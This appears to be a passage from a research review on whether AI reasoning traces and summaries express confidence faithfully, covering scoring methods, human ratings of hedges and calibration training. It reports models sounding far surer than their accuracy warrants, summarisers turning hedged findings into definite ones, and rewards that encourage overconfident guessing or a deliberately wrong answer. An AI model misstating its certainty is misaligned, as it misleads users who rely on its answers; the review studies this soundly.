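
| Batch | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Share right | Readers' belief | Only test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common misconception, stated flatly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Wording against intrinsic confidence |
| Habitual hedging in long traces | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Wording against correctness |
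| Bold claims read by experts | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Readers' belief against correctness |

In the misconception case, the model's wording matches its confidence, but readers are still misled. The habitual hedges happen to match the model's accuracy, but readers are impressed by the length of the traces and ignore the hedges. The experts know the subject well enough to discount the bold wording.

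Matching averages are only a minimum requirement. The wording in the second batch would still average 0.60 if it expressed 0.90 certainty in the wrong answers and 0.40 in the right ones. Each test therefore also needs a measure of discrimination, which is how well the expressed certainty separates right answers from wrong ones.

A trace can score about the same on the first test whether its answer is right or wrong. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, gave two models a story in which Emily moves a logbook and asked where Charles would look for it. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps and correctly chose the logbook's usual place. QwQ-32B took three steps and wrongly chose the place Emily had moved it to. On a scale where 1 means that wording and intrinsic confidence match perfectly, the trace with the right answer scored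 0.70 and the one with the wrong answer scored 0.67.

The term "faithfulness" can also mislead. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a match between perceived confidence and correctness, whereas Gani and colleagues use it for a match between wording and intrinsic confidence. A "faithfulness score" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which comparison it makes.

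### Putting numbers on phrases

Both tests of wording require a number for phrases such as "probably". Researchers usually get one by asking people what probability the phrase suggests to them. Several of the studies below use a survey of this kind by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider. One scale, which Gani and colleagues included in one of their prompts, puts "almost certain" at 0.92, "likely" at 0.71, "probably" at 0.69, "about even" at 0.51 and "unlikely" at 0.21.

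A single number for how confident an AI sounds hides a lot of disagreement. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) recruited ten people for each of seven languages and showed them 80 answers containing expressions of confidence. For each answer, people gave a lower and an upper bound for the probability the AI seemed to assign to the answer being right. English speakers' bounds averaged 0.39 and 0.61, a width of about 23 percentage points. The average width was 29 points in Hindi and 22 in Italian.

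The values also differed between languages, with Japanese speakers giving lower values to high-certainty phrases than speakers of the other six languages. Differences between the phrases themselves may partly explain this, because GPT-5 mini wrote them and native speakers did not check them in every language before the study.

Readers may differ more than these figures show. To screen out careless participants, the researchers dropped anyone who gave a high-certainty phrase a lower bound under 40% or a low-certainty phrase an upper bound over 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers, and some of the people dropped may have been paying attention but understood the phrases differently.

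One way to keep this disagreement in the data is to represent a phrase by a curve instead of a point. Terranova and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues both use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), and a larger sum α + β means closer agreement between readers. Yeh and colleagues then measure how much the truth would surprise those readers:

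Faithfulness Divergence = (α + β) × KL(belief after the truth ‖ belief before)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the curve moves when a right answer raises α by 1 or a wrong answer raises β by 1. Suppose a passage has α = 8 and β = 2, so readers put the chance of a right answer at 0.8 on average. The divergence is 0.12 if the answer is right and 1.80 if it is wrong. With the same mean but less agreement (α = 4, β = 1), a wrong answer gives 1.63. The measure therefore penalises a confident error more when readers agree about how confident it sounded. However, Yeh and colleagues took their values for hedging phrases from a panel of language models, so the agreement there is between models, not people.

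Once hedges have numerical values, researchers can also compare those values with how often the answers are correct. Terranova and colleagues estimated the value of a new phrase from the most similar phrases that people had rated, with an average error of 0.075. On open questions, the hedges of several mid-sized models had an expected calibration error of 0.49, too high to make them a usable guide to whether an answer was right. The average probability of the answer's tokens did slightly worse, at 0.54.

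A human scale can also exaggerate the distinctions a model makes. Liu and Cohan averaged each model's own confidence for each hedge it used. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, these averages barely differed, with a standard deviation of about 8% of their mean, but on the human scale "almost certain" is 41 points above "about even". The human scale is still the right one for judging what users are told, because users don't know how a particular model uses its words.

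### Can a language model stand in for human raters?

Paying people to rate every step of thousands of traces would be expensive, so most studies use a language model to score decisiveness. Counting words from a fixed list would be cheaper, but Pandey and colleagues point out that such a list can miss phrasing peculiar to one model.

The quality of these judges depends heavily on the model and the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) used Gemini Ultra, whose scores generally fell within the usual range of human ratings. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested the same scoring method on 300 hedged answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings. Its own prompt, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, reached 0.67 on those answers and 0.68 on 800 longer texts.

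Gani and colleagues switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, which reached 0.88 on short hedged answers but only 0.63 on longer texts. The short-answer figure may overstate the judge's performance, because its prompt already contains the order or the value of several phrases from the survey used to test it.

Some of the scored examples in the prompt are also questionable. In one, there is "little chance" that anyone other than a named person directed a film. This implies near certainty about who directed it, but the sentence's score is 0.129, roughly the value of "little chance" on its own. Another sentence contains "likely", which is worth 0.71 on the scale above, but its score is 0.267. The examples seem to mix the probability a phrase suggests with how forceful a sentence sounds.

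The judge's errors make a model look less faithful than it is. On the longer texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash was typically off by about 0.19. If its errors on reasoning steps were similar and normally distributed, a model whose wording matched its confidence perfectly would score only about 0.85 out of 1.

### Faithful calibration in short answers

Yona and colleagues introduced the score on which later work builds. They break a response into the claims it makes, because one response can be sure of some claims and unsure of others. In "Barack Obama is an American politician. I think he was born in 1961", only the year of birth is hedged. The score for a response with *n* claims is

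faithfulness = 1 − (1 ÷ n) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

They estimated intrinsic confidence from 20 more answers to the same question, much as Liu and Cohan later did. The score falls if the model hedges too little or too much.

With a simple average over questions, a model that always sounds certain and has an average intrinsic confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9 without adjusting its wording. To avoid this, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence and give every bin equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that always sounds certain gets a cMFG of about 0.5, because it scores near 1 in the top bin and near 0 in the bottom one.

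Five models from the GPT and Gemini families scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised some of their scores, to as high as 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, but the link between decisiveness and confidence remained weak.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. When the prompt didn't ask the models to express uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The best simple prompt for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. They then wrote system prompts that told the model it was highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On one set of questions, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. A version with the hedges but no mention of self-awareness scored 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the gain came from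 the hedges. Human raters preferred responses produced with the new system prompts over responses to a simple request for hedging in 83% of comparisons.

A model can get a high cMFG even if its wording doesn't follow its confidence, though. A model that made every answer sound 0.5 certain would be off by 0.25 on average across the ten bins, and so would score 0.75. GPT-4o mini's best result is no better than this. To show that wording follows confidence, a study also needs to report the correlation between the two. In Liu and colleagues' main tests with simple prompts, that correlation was weak for most models.

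Very low scores are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that two methods for making confidence match accuracy cut cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29, and they conclude that such methods harm faithful calibration. But cMFG cannot fall below 0.25 if each answer makes one claim and every bin contains answers, and 30 of the 32 scores were below 0.25. The most likely explanation is that many bins were empty and counted as failures. Their main results are better evidence that faithful calibration and accuracy are separate, because cMFG was only weakly related to expected calibration error and the Brier score for most models.

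### Scoring a reasoning trace step by step

The short-answer method doesn't carry over easily to reasoning traces. If a model answers again from the beginning, it may take different steps in a different order, so there is nothing to compare with step 12 of the original. Gani and colleagues deal with this by splitting a trace at its blank lines and scoring each step where it stands. A language model gives each step a decisiveness score, D. They estimate the intrinsic confidence in the step, C, in three ways:

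- The hidden-state method uses the model's hidden states to decide which links between a step and the one before it are relevant, then averages the token probabilities through those links. It carries confidence forward by adding 40% of the current step's value to 60% of the running total. If confidence is 0.9 at one step and 0.3 at the next, the second step gets 0.66, so a sudden doubt shows up only gradually.
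- The token-probability method measures how strongly one candidate dominates at each token, as NeuralConf's input does, but with the five most likely candidates instead of 20. The researchers divide the result by 8 and cap it at 1 to put it on the same scale as decisiveness.
- The resampling method gives the model the question and all the earlier steps, then generates ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. C is the share that a small language model judges consistent with the original step. To save computing time, the researchers apply it to at most 20 steps per trace.

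The score for a step is 1 − |D − C|, and the score for a trace is the average over its steps. Here is an invented trace with three steps:

| Step | D | C | D − C | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.45 | 0.55 |

The trace scores (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.55) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.78, which looks respectable even though step 3 is badly overclaimed. If step 3 states the answer, it is the step most readers will remember. The score would be the same if the model had sounded too doubtful by the same amount, because the formula uses only the size of the gap, not its direction. A report on a single rationale should therefore give the worst step and the signed gap as well as the average.

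For a whole set of questions, Gani and colleagues adapt cMFG. Reasoning models often use only part of the confidence scale, which leaves many fixed bins empty. Their version, cMFG*, puts equal numbers of traces in each bin and weights each bin by the width *w* of the confidence range it covers:

cMFG* = Σ (w × average trace score in the bin) ÷ Σ w

Suppose half the traces have confidence between 0.5 and 0.7 and an average score of 0.60, and the other half have confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 and an average score of 0.90. Then cMFG* is (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90) ÷ 0.3 = 0.70, compared with a plain average of 0.75. This method avoids empty bins, but a constant hedge can still score well. If confidence were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and didn't vary within a trace, wording that always expressed 0.75 confidence would score 0.875.

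### Decisive wording on questions the models get wrong

The main results cover two reasoning models and five sets of questions. The table shows two of those sets, AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam, along with the averages over all five. The last three columns give cMFG* for each way of estimating confidence.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Hidden states | Token probabilities | Resampling |
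|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.628 | 0.834 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Last Exam | 0.063 | 0.680 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.651 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, all five | 0.499 | 0.717 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.869 | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.766 | 0.665 |
| QwQ-32B, Last Exam | 0.112 | 0.545 | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B, all five | 0.585 | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.674 |

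DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy fell from 0.628 on AIME to 0.063 on Humanity's Last Exam, while its decisiveness fell only from 0.834 to 0.680. Its faithfulness scores hardly changed, because its intrinsic confidence also stayed high. One measure of this confidence, based on token probability, fell from 0.909 to 0.726. The wording fairly reflected the model's confidence, which was far too high for its accuracy.

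The gap between decisiveness and accuracy isn't strictly a calibration error, because decisiveness here is averaged over steps, and many steps in a failed solution are correct. Certain wording is justified in a step like "Let x be the number of apples" even if the final answer is wrong. A stricter test of wording against correctness would score only the sentences that state or assess the answer. Some wrong answers may also come from unfinished traces, since many of DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces on these two sets ended near the limit of about 20,000 tokens.

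Prompting did little to improve faithfulness. Gani and colleagues asked the models to express their uncertainty in the trace and, in another condition, added the kind of self-awareness prompt that had worked for short answers. The average change in cMFG* was close to zero with all three estimates. Accuracy improved in some cases. DeepSeek-R1-8B rose from 0.628 to 0.772 on AIME, but that could be partly because more of its traces finished within the limit.

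Training models to reason made matters worse. The researchers compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long traces by DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on SuperGPQA, the set of graduate-level questions, using the hidden-state estimate:

| Model | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary → reasoning | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.821 → 0.529 |
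| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary → reasoning | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.884 → 0.642 |

The trained models wrote far more hesitation and self-correction, but their estimated confidence did not fall. They seem to have learned the style of doubt from the traces they imitated. This fits the finding that "wait" is about as common after a model has settled on an answer as before. It is also compatible with Yoon and colleagues' evidence that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence, because a number stated at the end can be accurate even if the tone of the earlier steps is not.

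Other kinds of training had the opposite effect. DeepSeek-R1-8B is a Qwen3 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and its cMFG* on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.785, compared with 0.546 for Qwen's own reasoning version. Its wording was more decisive and its token-level confidence was lower, which brought the two closer together. So a model's size or type is a poor predictor of how faithful its wording will be.

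### When the estimates of confidence disagree

Of the two models in the main table, DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful by the hidden-state and token-probability estimates, while QwQ-32B is ahead by resampling. The resampling difference is only 0.014 and could be due to chance, but the estimates also disagree about individual traces. QwQ-32B's trace for one legal question had an average decisiveness of 0.565. Its intrinsic confidence was 0.676 by token probabilities, 0.726 by hidden states and 0.880 by resampling, which gave faithfulness scores of 0.870, 0.747 and 0.615.

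The three methods measure different things. Resampling measures whether the model would take the same step again, so a wrong answer can still score high. QwQ-32B's wrong answer about the logbook, for example, had a resampling confidence of 1. Token probabilities depend partly on how predictable the phrasing is, so a stock sentence can score high even when the model has little confidence in its content. This may be why decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-probability estimate across traces, but at only 0.10 with the resampling estimate.

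The scale of each estimate is partly arbitrary too. If the researchers had divided the token-probability figures by 10 instead of 8, a C of 0.80 would have become 0.64, and every gap would have changed. The scale also affects whether models seem to overclaim. In the published figures, confidence exceeded decisiveness in 54% of cases with token probabilities and 65% with hidden states, so models sounded too doubtful more often than too sure. With resampling, they sounded too doubtful and too sure about equally often.

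Anyone who claims that one model is more faithful than another therefore needs to show that the claim holds under several estimates, or at least say which estimate they used. Correlations are useful here because changing the divisor would hardly affect them. A developer who tried all three estimates and published only the most favorable one could make either of these models look better.

### Measuring what readers believe

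No score for wording can establish what readers will conclude from it. That takes an experiment that varies the wording, the soundness of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer separately. The two experiments on wording described earlier each covered part of this design, but neither asked readers for the probability that a factual answer was right. A full version could work like this:

1. Choose several dozen factual questions with undisputed answers that most participants can't answer unaided. Using many questions prevents one unusually persuasive trace from deciding the result.
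2. Prepare right and wrong answers to each question, with sound and flawed reasoning.
3. Write hedged, neutral and confident versions of each rationale, with the same steps and nearly the same length. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.
4. Show each person each question only once, with combinations assigned at random.
5. Ask for the probability that the answer is right, from 0 to 100%, before and after the person reads the rationale.
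6. Then ask whether they would accept the answer, whether any step is wrong, and how sure the AI sounded.

The last question matters because how sure the AI sounds and how likely it is to be right are separate judgements, and Terranova and colleagues asked only about the AI's apparent confidence. Asking about both would show whether readers noticed the wording and whether it affected their judgement of whether the AI was right. It would also provide human decisiveness scores for checking an automated judge.

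Valid steps from true premises can't lead to a wrong answer, so the "sound reasoning, wrong answer" pairing has to mean something like a correct derivation followed by a miscopied result. Researchers should analyse these cases separately, since readers can catch them just by comparing the last two lines.

The main result would be whether confident wording raises belief in right answers more than in wrong ones. If it raised average belief in right answers from 70% to 80% and in wrong answers from 50% to 60%, readers would be no better at telling the two apart. If everyone gave the average figure and half the answers were right, their Brier score would worsen from 0.17 to 0.20. If 80% were right, it would improve from 0.122 to 0.104. Researchers should therefore use a realistic share of right answers, or report right and wrong answers separately so that others can recalculate the result. They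 should treat error flags the same way, calculating d′ for each wording.

Such an experiment would need about 4,700 judgements, or about 390 people judging 12 answers each, to detect a 5-point difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. This assumes independent judgements with a standard deviation of 25 points and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

### Why a summary needs its own score

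Researchers should take intrinsic confidence from the model that solved the problem and decisiveness from the text shown to the user, because a summariser can change how certain an answer sounds. For example, a model might have an intrinsic confidence of 0.60 in its answer and present it in the trace with a decisiveness of 0.60. If the summariser rewords the answer as a flat statement with a decisiveness of 0.95, the trace is perfectly faithful, but the text the user sees overstates the model's confidence by 0.35.

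For closed models, outsiders can only score the summary's wording, check the answers, and ask the same question repeatedly to see how often the answer changes. Gani and colleagues' step-by-step estimates require the raw trace, and two of the estimates also require the model's internal values.

No study appears to have systematically compared the hedging in reasoning traces before and after summarising. Pandey and colleagues found fewer hedges in summaries than in full traces, but the summaries and the traces came from different models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) comes closest to direct evidence, with a small manual comparison that includes one summary in which a hedged recollection became a definite value.

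Studies of other kinds of text suggest the problem could be common. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia", then checked the findings that remained in the summaries. The "careful" prompt also included instructions to preserve uncertain statements.

| Model | Same level of certainty: plain prompt | Careful prompt | Made definite: plain prompt | Careful prompt |
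|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |

The models added doubt to only about 2% of findings, so their errors overwhelmingly made findings sound more certain. When asked directly, Gemini classified the level of uncertainty correctly 78% of the time, which suggests that it often dropped hedges it could identify. The exact percentages are uncertain because about a third of the original phrases expressed definite absence ("no pneumonia") rather than doubt, and human reviewers judged only 82% of the automatically extracted phrases and findings to be correct.

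*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) found a more mixed pattern in summaries of 74 Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I wonder", fell from about 4.6% of words to 0.9%, while more formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became slightly more common. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the summaries were not simply more assertive. Reasoning traces are full of conversational hedges, so their summaries might lose them too, but the summariser in this study was a small, older model.

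Du and colleagues' method of following each claim from the source to the summary suits reasoning summaries better than counting hedges in each text. A good summary can drop a "maybe" about an approach the model abandoned, but it should keep doubt about the answer itself, and a hedge count doesn't distinguish these cases. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes suitable questions, such as whether a summary presents a tentative claim from the source as certain. Developers who have both the raw traces and the summaries could make this comparison now.

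## Can the wording be made to match reliability, and does that help readers?

Prompting does little to make the wording of long traces match a model's confidence, but training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy. Most training methods improve a confidence score that the model gives after its reasoning, and don't address the tone of the reasoning itself. Researchers have tested most of these methods without human readers, so there is little evidence on whether readers benefit.

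### Why training may favour confident text

Developers usually train a model partly by having raters compare two answers and teaching the model to write more like the one they prefer. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, the model learns to write that way. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the Marvin experiments, also examined collections of such ratings and found that raters were biased against text expressing uncertainty.

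Reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. A model attempts each question several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt usually scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages overconfident guessing. A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average if it guesses and 0 if it declines to answer. The guess scores the same whether it sounds sure or doubtful, so this scoring does not penalize overconfident wording.

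They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the needed paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, which explains why expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The Brier score after training was also 0.37. A model that was wrong 37% of the time and always stated 100% confidence would get the same ECE and Brier score. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

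### A reward that makes honesty the best policy

Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Under the ordinary reward it earns 0.60 on average whatever confidence it states. With the penalty, its average reward depends on what it states:

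| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If *p* is the chance of being right and *q* is the stated confidence, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². Any gap between the two lowers the reward, so the model does best by stating *p*. It then earns p² on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right could earn at most 0.09 on average.

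The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, the honest model would average −0.24 and could raise its score to 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. The penalty also needs an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as a model becomes more certain of a wrong answer, would give the honest model an average of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

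### How well do calibration rewards work?

With the new reward, the same model reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, and its accuracy was 62.1%, almost as high as before. The model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, but the reward mattered much more. ECE was 0.09 with the new reward and no analysis, and 0.34 when the researchers asked the model rewarded only for correct answers to write an analysis.

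*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* describes the same formula with the square multiplied out. If q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. On factual questions, training with this reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and left accuracy about the same. The share of errors in which the model stated more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

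*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Suppose the model solves a question in three of ten attempts. The reward encourages it to state 30% beforehand every time, but to finish with high confidence on the three right answers and low confidence on the seven wrong ones. With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 on mathematics, compared with 0.059 for the best method that used only one confidence estimate.

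For a 30-billion-parameter model, *CALIBER* had a negligible advantage on mathematics. Its expected calibration error was 0.022, compared with 0.029 for the reward from Damani and colleagues, which had slightly better discrimination. The researchers also chose the best version of each model using the same 1,000 questions they used to report these results, so such small differences mean little.

#### When a model never tries low confidence

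Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of their answers were wrong. They prove that the training signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. A model that almost never says "40%" therefore has little chance to learn when 40% would be right.

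Qwen3-8B showed this problem after training with the Brier penalty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues address this by first showing the model examples with a wide range of confidence levels. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, a right answer gets a target of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.20. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from those with right answers.

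Adding this step improved average calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. It also helped when models stated their confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", which is closer to ordinary wording than a number. With these levels, ECE on general questions fell from 0.241 to 0.203.

The table compares models trained only on right and wrong answers with the same models trained for calibration. The last two rows combine the Brier penalty with the extra step.

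| Method | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA, used in training | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Brier penalty, Qwen2.5-7B | Six other sets | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Confidence before and after, 7B model | Mathematics, as in training | 0.211 → 0.028 | 0.502 → 0.806 |
| Confidence before and after, 7B model | SimpleQA | 0.789 → 0.296 | 0.627 → 0.669 |
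| Extra step and Brier penalty, Qwen3-8B | Eight mathematics sets | 0.315 → 0.086 | 0.732 → 0.863 |
| Extra step and Brier penalty, Qwen3-8B | Eight general sets | 0.515 → 0.182 | 0.642 → 0.713 |

Calibration improved everywhere, but all three models remained much less reliable on subjects unlike their training questions. Users ask about many subjects, so the results on unfamiliar questions are the better guide to ordinary use. The researchers measured only the models' stated confidence, so the results don't show whether it would help people make better decisions.

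#### What changes inside the model?

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* also compares a model's hidden states before and after confidence training. The researchers worked out which confidence digit the model's late layers favoured. Before training, the layers favoured high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, they favoured low digits for many wrong answers, although the overall arrangement of the hidden states had barely changed.

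They conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had. That fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma had stored an assessment of its answer before anyone asked for one. The similar arrangement is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because a small but important change might hardly affect an overall measure of similarity.

### Putting doubt into the reasoning

The same paper describes a model that learns to insert an uncertainty marker while it reasons. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and none with it. If adding the marker doesn't change the answer, the model scores higher on average by leaving it out whenever its chance of being right is above about 57%. A trace without a marker could therefore lead to an answer that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

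After training, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% across six sets of factual questions. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain is probably because the untrained model left out the required answer line in about 41% of its responses.

The researchers designed the marker and the stated confidence mainly as signals for software that decides when to search for more information. When searching only if its stated confidence was low, the trained model searched on 48.1% of questions and answered 41.6% of all questions correctly. The untrained model answered 28.4% correctly when it searched every time. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of better-timed searches from that of a better model, but it suggests that expressed doubt can be useful regardless of how readers respond to it.

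Training on confidence alone can also change the wording of the reasoning. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained two small models to state how often they solved each question, without examples of reasoning to imitate. After training, one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, checked its work in 20% of its responses to school mathematics problems, up from less than 1.5%. It did so mostly when its confidence was low. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.207 to 0.057.

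Jang and colleagues suggest that this visible checking could tell users when the model is uncertain. But it might also mislead them, because the least confident answers could look the most thorough. At the lowest confidence level, responses were nearly five times as long as the original model's average, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more.

### Matching confidence to the quality of the rationale

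In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to be confident only when their rationales supported their answers. A second language model, which wasn't given the right answers, scored this support from 0 to 1. Training rewarded right answers and penalised both confidence in wrong answers and confidence that exceeded the support score. Users don't see this confidence, which is the probability the model gives its chosen option.

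The researchers then tested whether surface features of the rationale could predict if the answer was right. On MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.741 after this training and 0.592 after training only on right and wrong answers. The untrained model scored 0.665, so about half of that difference exists because ordinary training lowered the score. The remaining gain of 0.076 over the untrained model is about as large as its margin of error with 500 test questions.

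The features included hedges, but also length, number of steps, repetition and the share of digits, so the result doesn't show that hedges became more informative. The gains for the other two models on MathQA were small. On medical and science questions, most scores were between 0.50 (chance) and 0.60.

A more serious problem is that rationales can score well even when the answer is wrong. On medical questions, the average support score for Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.81 to 0.94 and the gap between confidence and support shrank by two thirds, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. Even if every right answer had received a perfect score, the wrong ones would still have averaged 0.87. The gap shrank mainly because the rationales looked better, including those for wrong answers. Two other judges gave lower scores but also reported large increases. Xiong and colleagues say that future work should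 compare such scores with human assessments. If readers also found the rationales for wrong answers more convincing, they would be worse off.

### Changing how an answer sounds

Researchers can also adjust the wording without retraining the model. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that a single direction in a model's hidden states governs how uncertain its answer sounds. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers in a hidden state. Adding the pattern makes the answer sound less sure, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

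Ji and colleagues found that how uncertain an answer sounded was only moderately related to the model's own uncertainty. The mismatch between the two predicted false answers better than the model's uncertainty alone, so there was most reason to doubt a confident answer when the model was internally unsure. They then adjusted the direction in the model's internal activations that controls how uncertain it sounds as it wrote short answers. This reduced confident false answers by about 30%, which would turn 20 in every 100 answers into 14. That figure alone doesn't show how much readers would benefit, because a false answer can stop counting as confident once it contains a hedge. It also leaves out any correct answers that gained an unnecessary hedge.

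Yeh and colleagues instead rewrite the finished answer in four steps:

1. They estimate confidence in the answer, for example by checking how many of 20 attempts agree with it.
2. They correct that estimate using questions with known answers. If answers with an estimate of 90% are right only 70% of the time, the correction lowers it to about 70%.
3. They look up hedges whose usual interpretation matches the corrected figure.
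4. A language model rewrites the answer with one of those hedges.

When the correction was derived from the same kind of questions it was tested on, calibration error in the rewritten text fell by an average of 38% to 59%, depending on the question set and how confidence was estimated. The method also improved calibration on other kinds of questions, though sometimes by only 12%. The correction can't improve discrimination much, because it normally keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

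The same panel of language models supplied the values for the hedges and stood in for readers, so these tests partly show that the panel interprets hedges consistently. Yeh and colleagues compared the panel's ratings with human ones but did not measure whether people made better judgements after reading the rewritten answers.

The method could suit summaries of reasoning traces, because the summariser could receive a corrected confidence figure and choose its wording accordingly.

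### Training on what readers believe

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made the reader part of a two-stage training method. They count a text as well calibrated if it leads its reader to well-calibrated beliefs, which is very close to reader calibration.

First, Llama 2 7B wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model combined these into a summary that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. If nine paragraphs in ten named the same band, the summary might express 90% confidence in that claim. Llama then learned to write such summaries itself.

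Second, a simulated reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the true answer, so the reward was −0.51 for a probability of 60% and −3.00 for 5%. This reward doesn't encourage deliberately wrong answers, because Llama scores well only if the reader gives the true answer a high probability.

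Band and colleagues then tested the paragraphs on people, using trivia questions. Readers' confidence matched their accuracy much better than when they read paragraphs from a version of Llama rewarded only for being factual, and their accuracy was about the same. Their confidence also varied widely between questions, so the improvement didn't come simply from making everyone moderately doubtful.

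This is the best evidence here that training can help readers, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants to ignore what they already knew, whereas real readers have their own opinions and may ignore those in the text. The wording of doubt was also very explicit, with phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". An occasional "perhaps" in a long trace would probably affect readers less. The tests used paragraphs from an older model rather than a reasoning trace.

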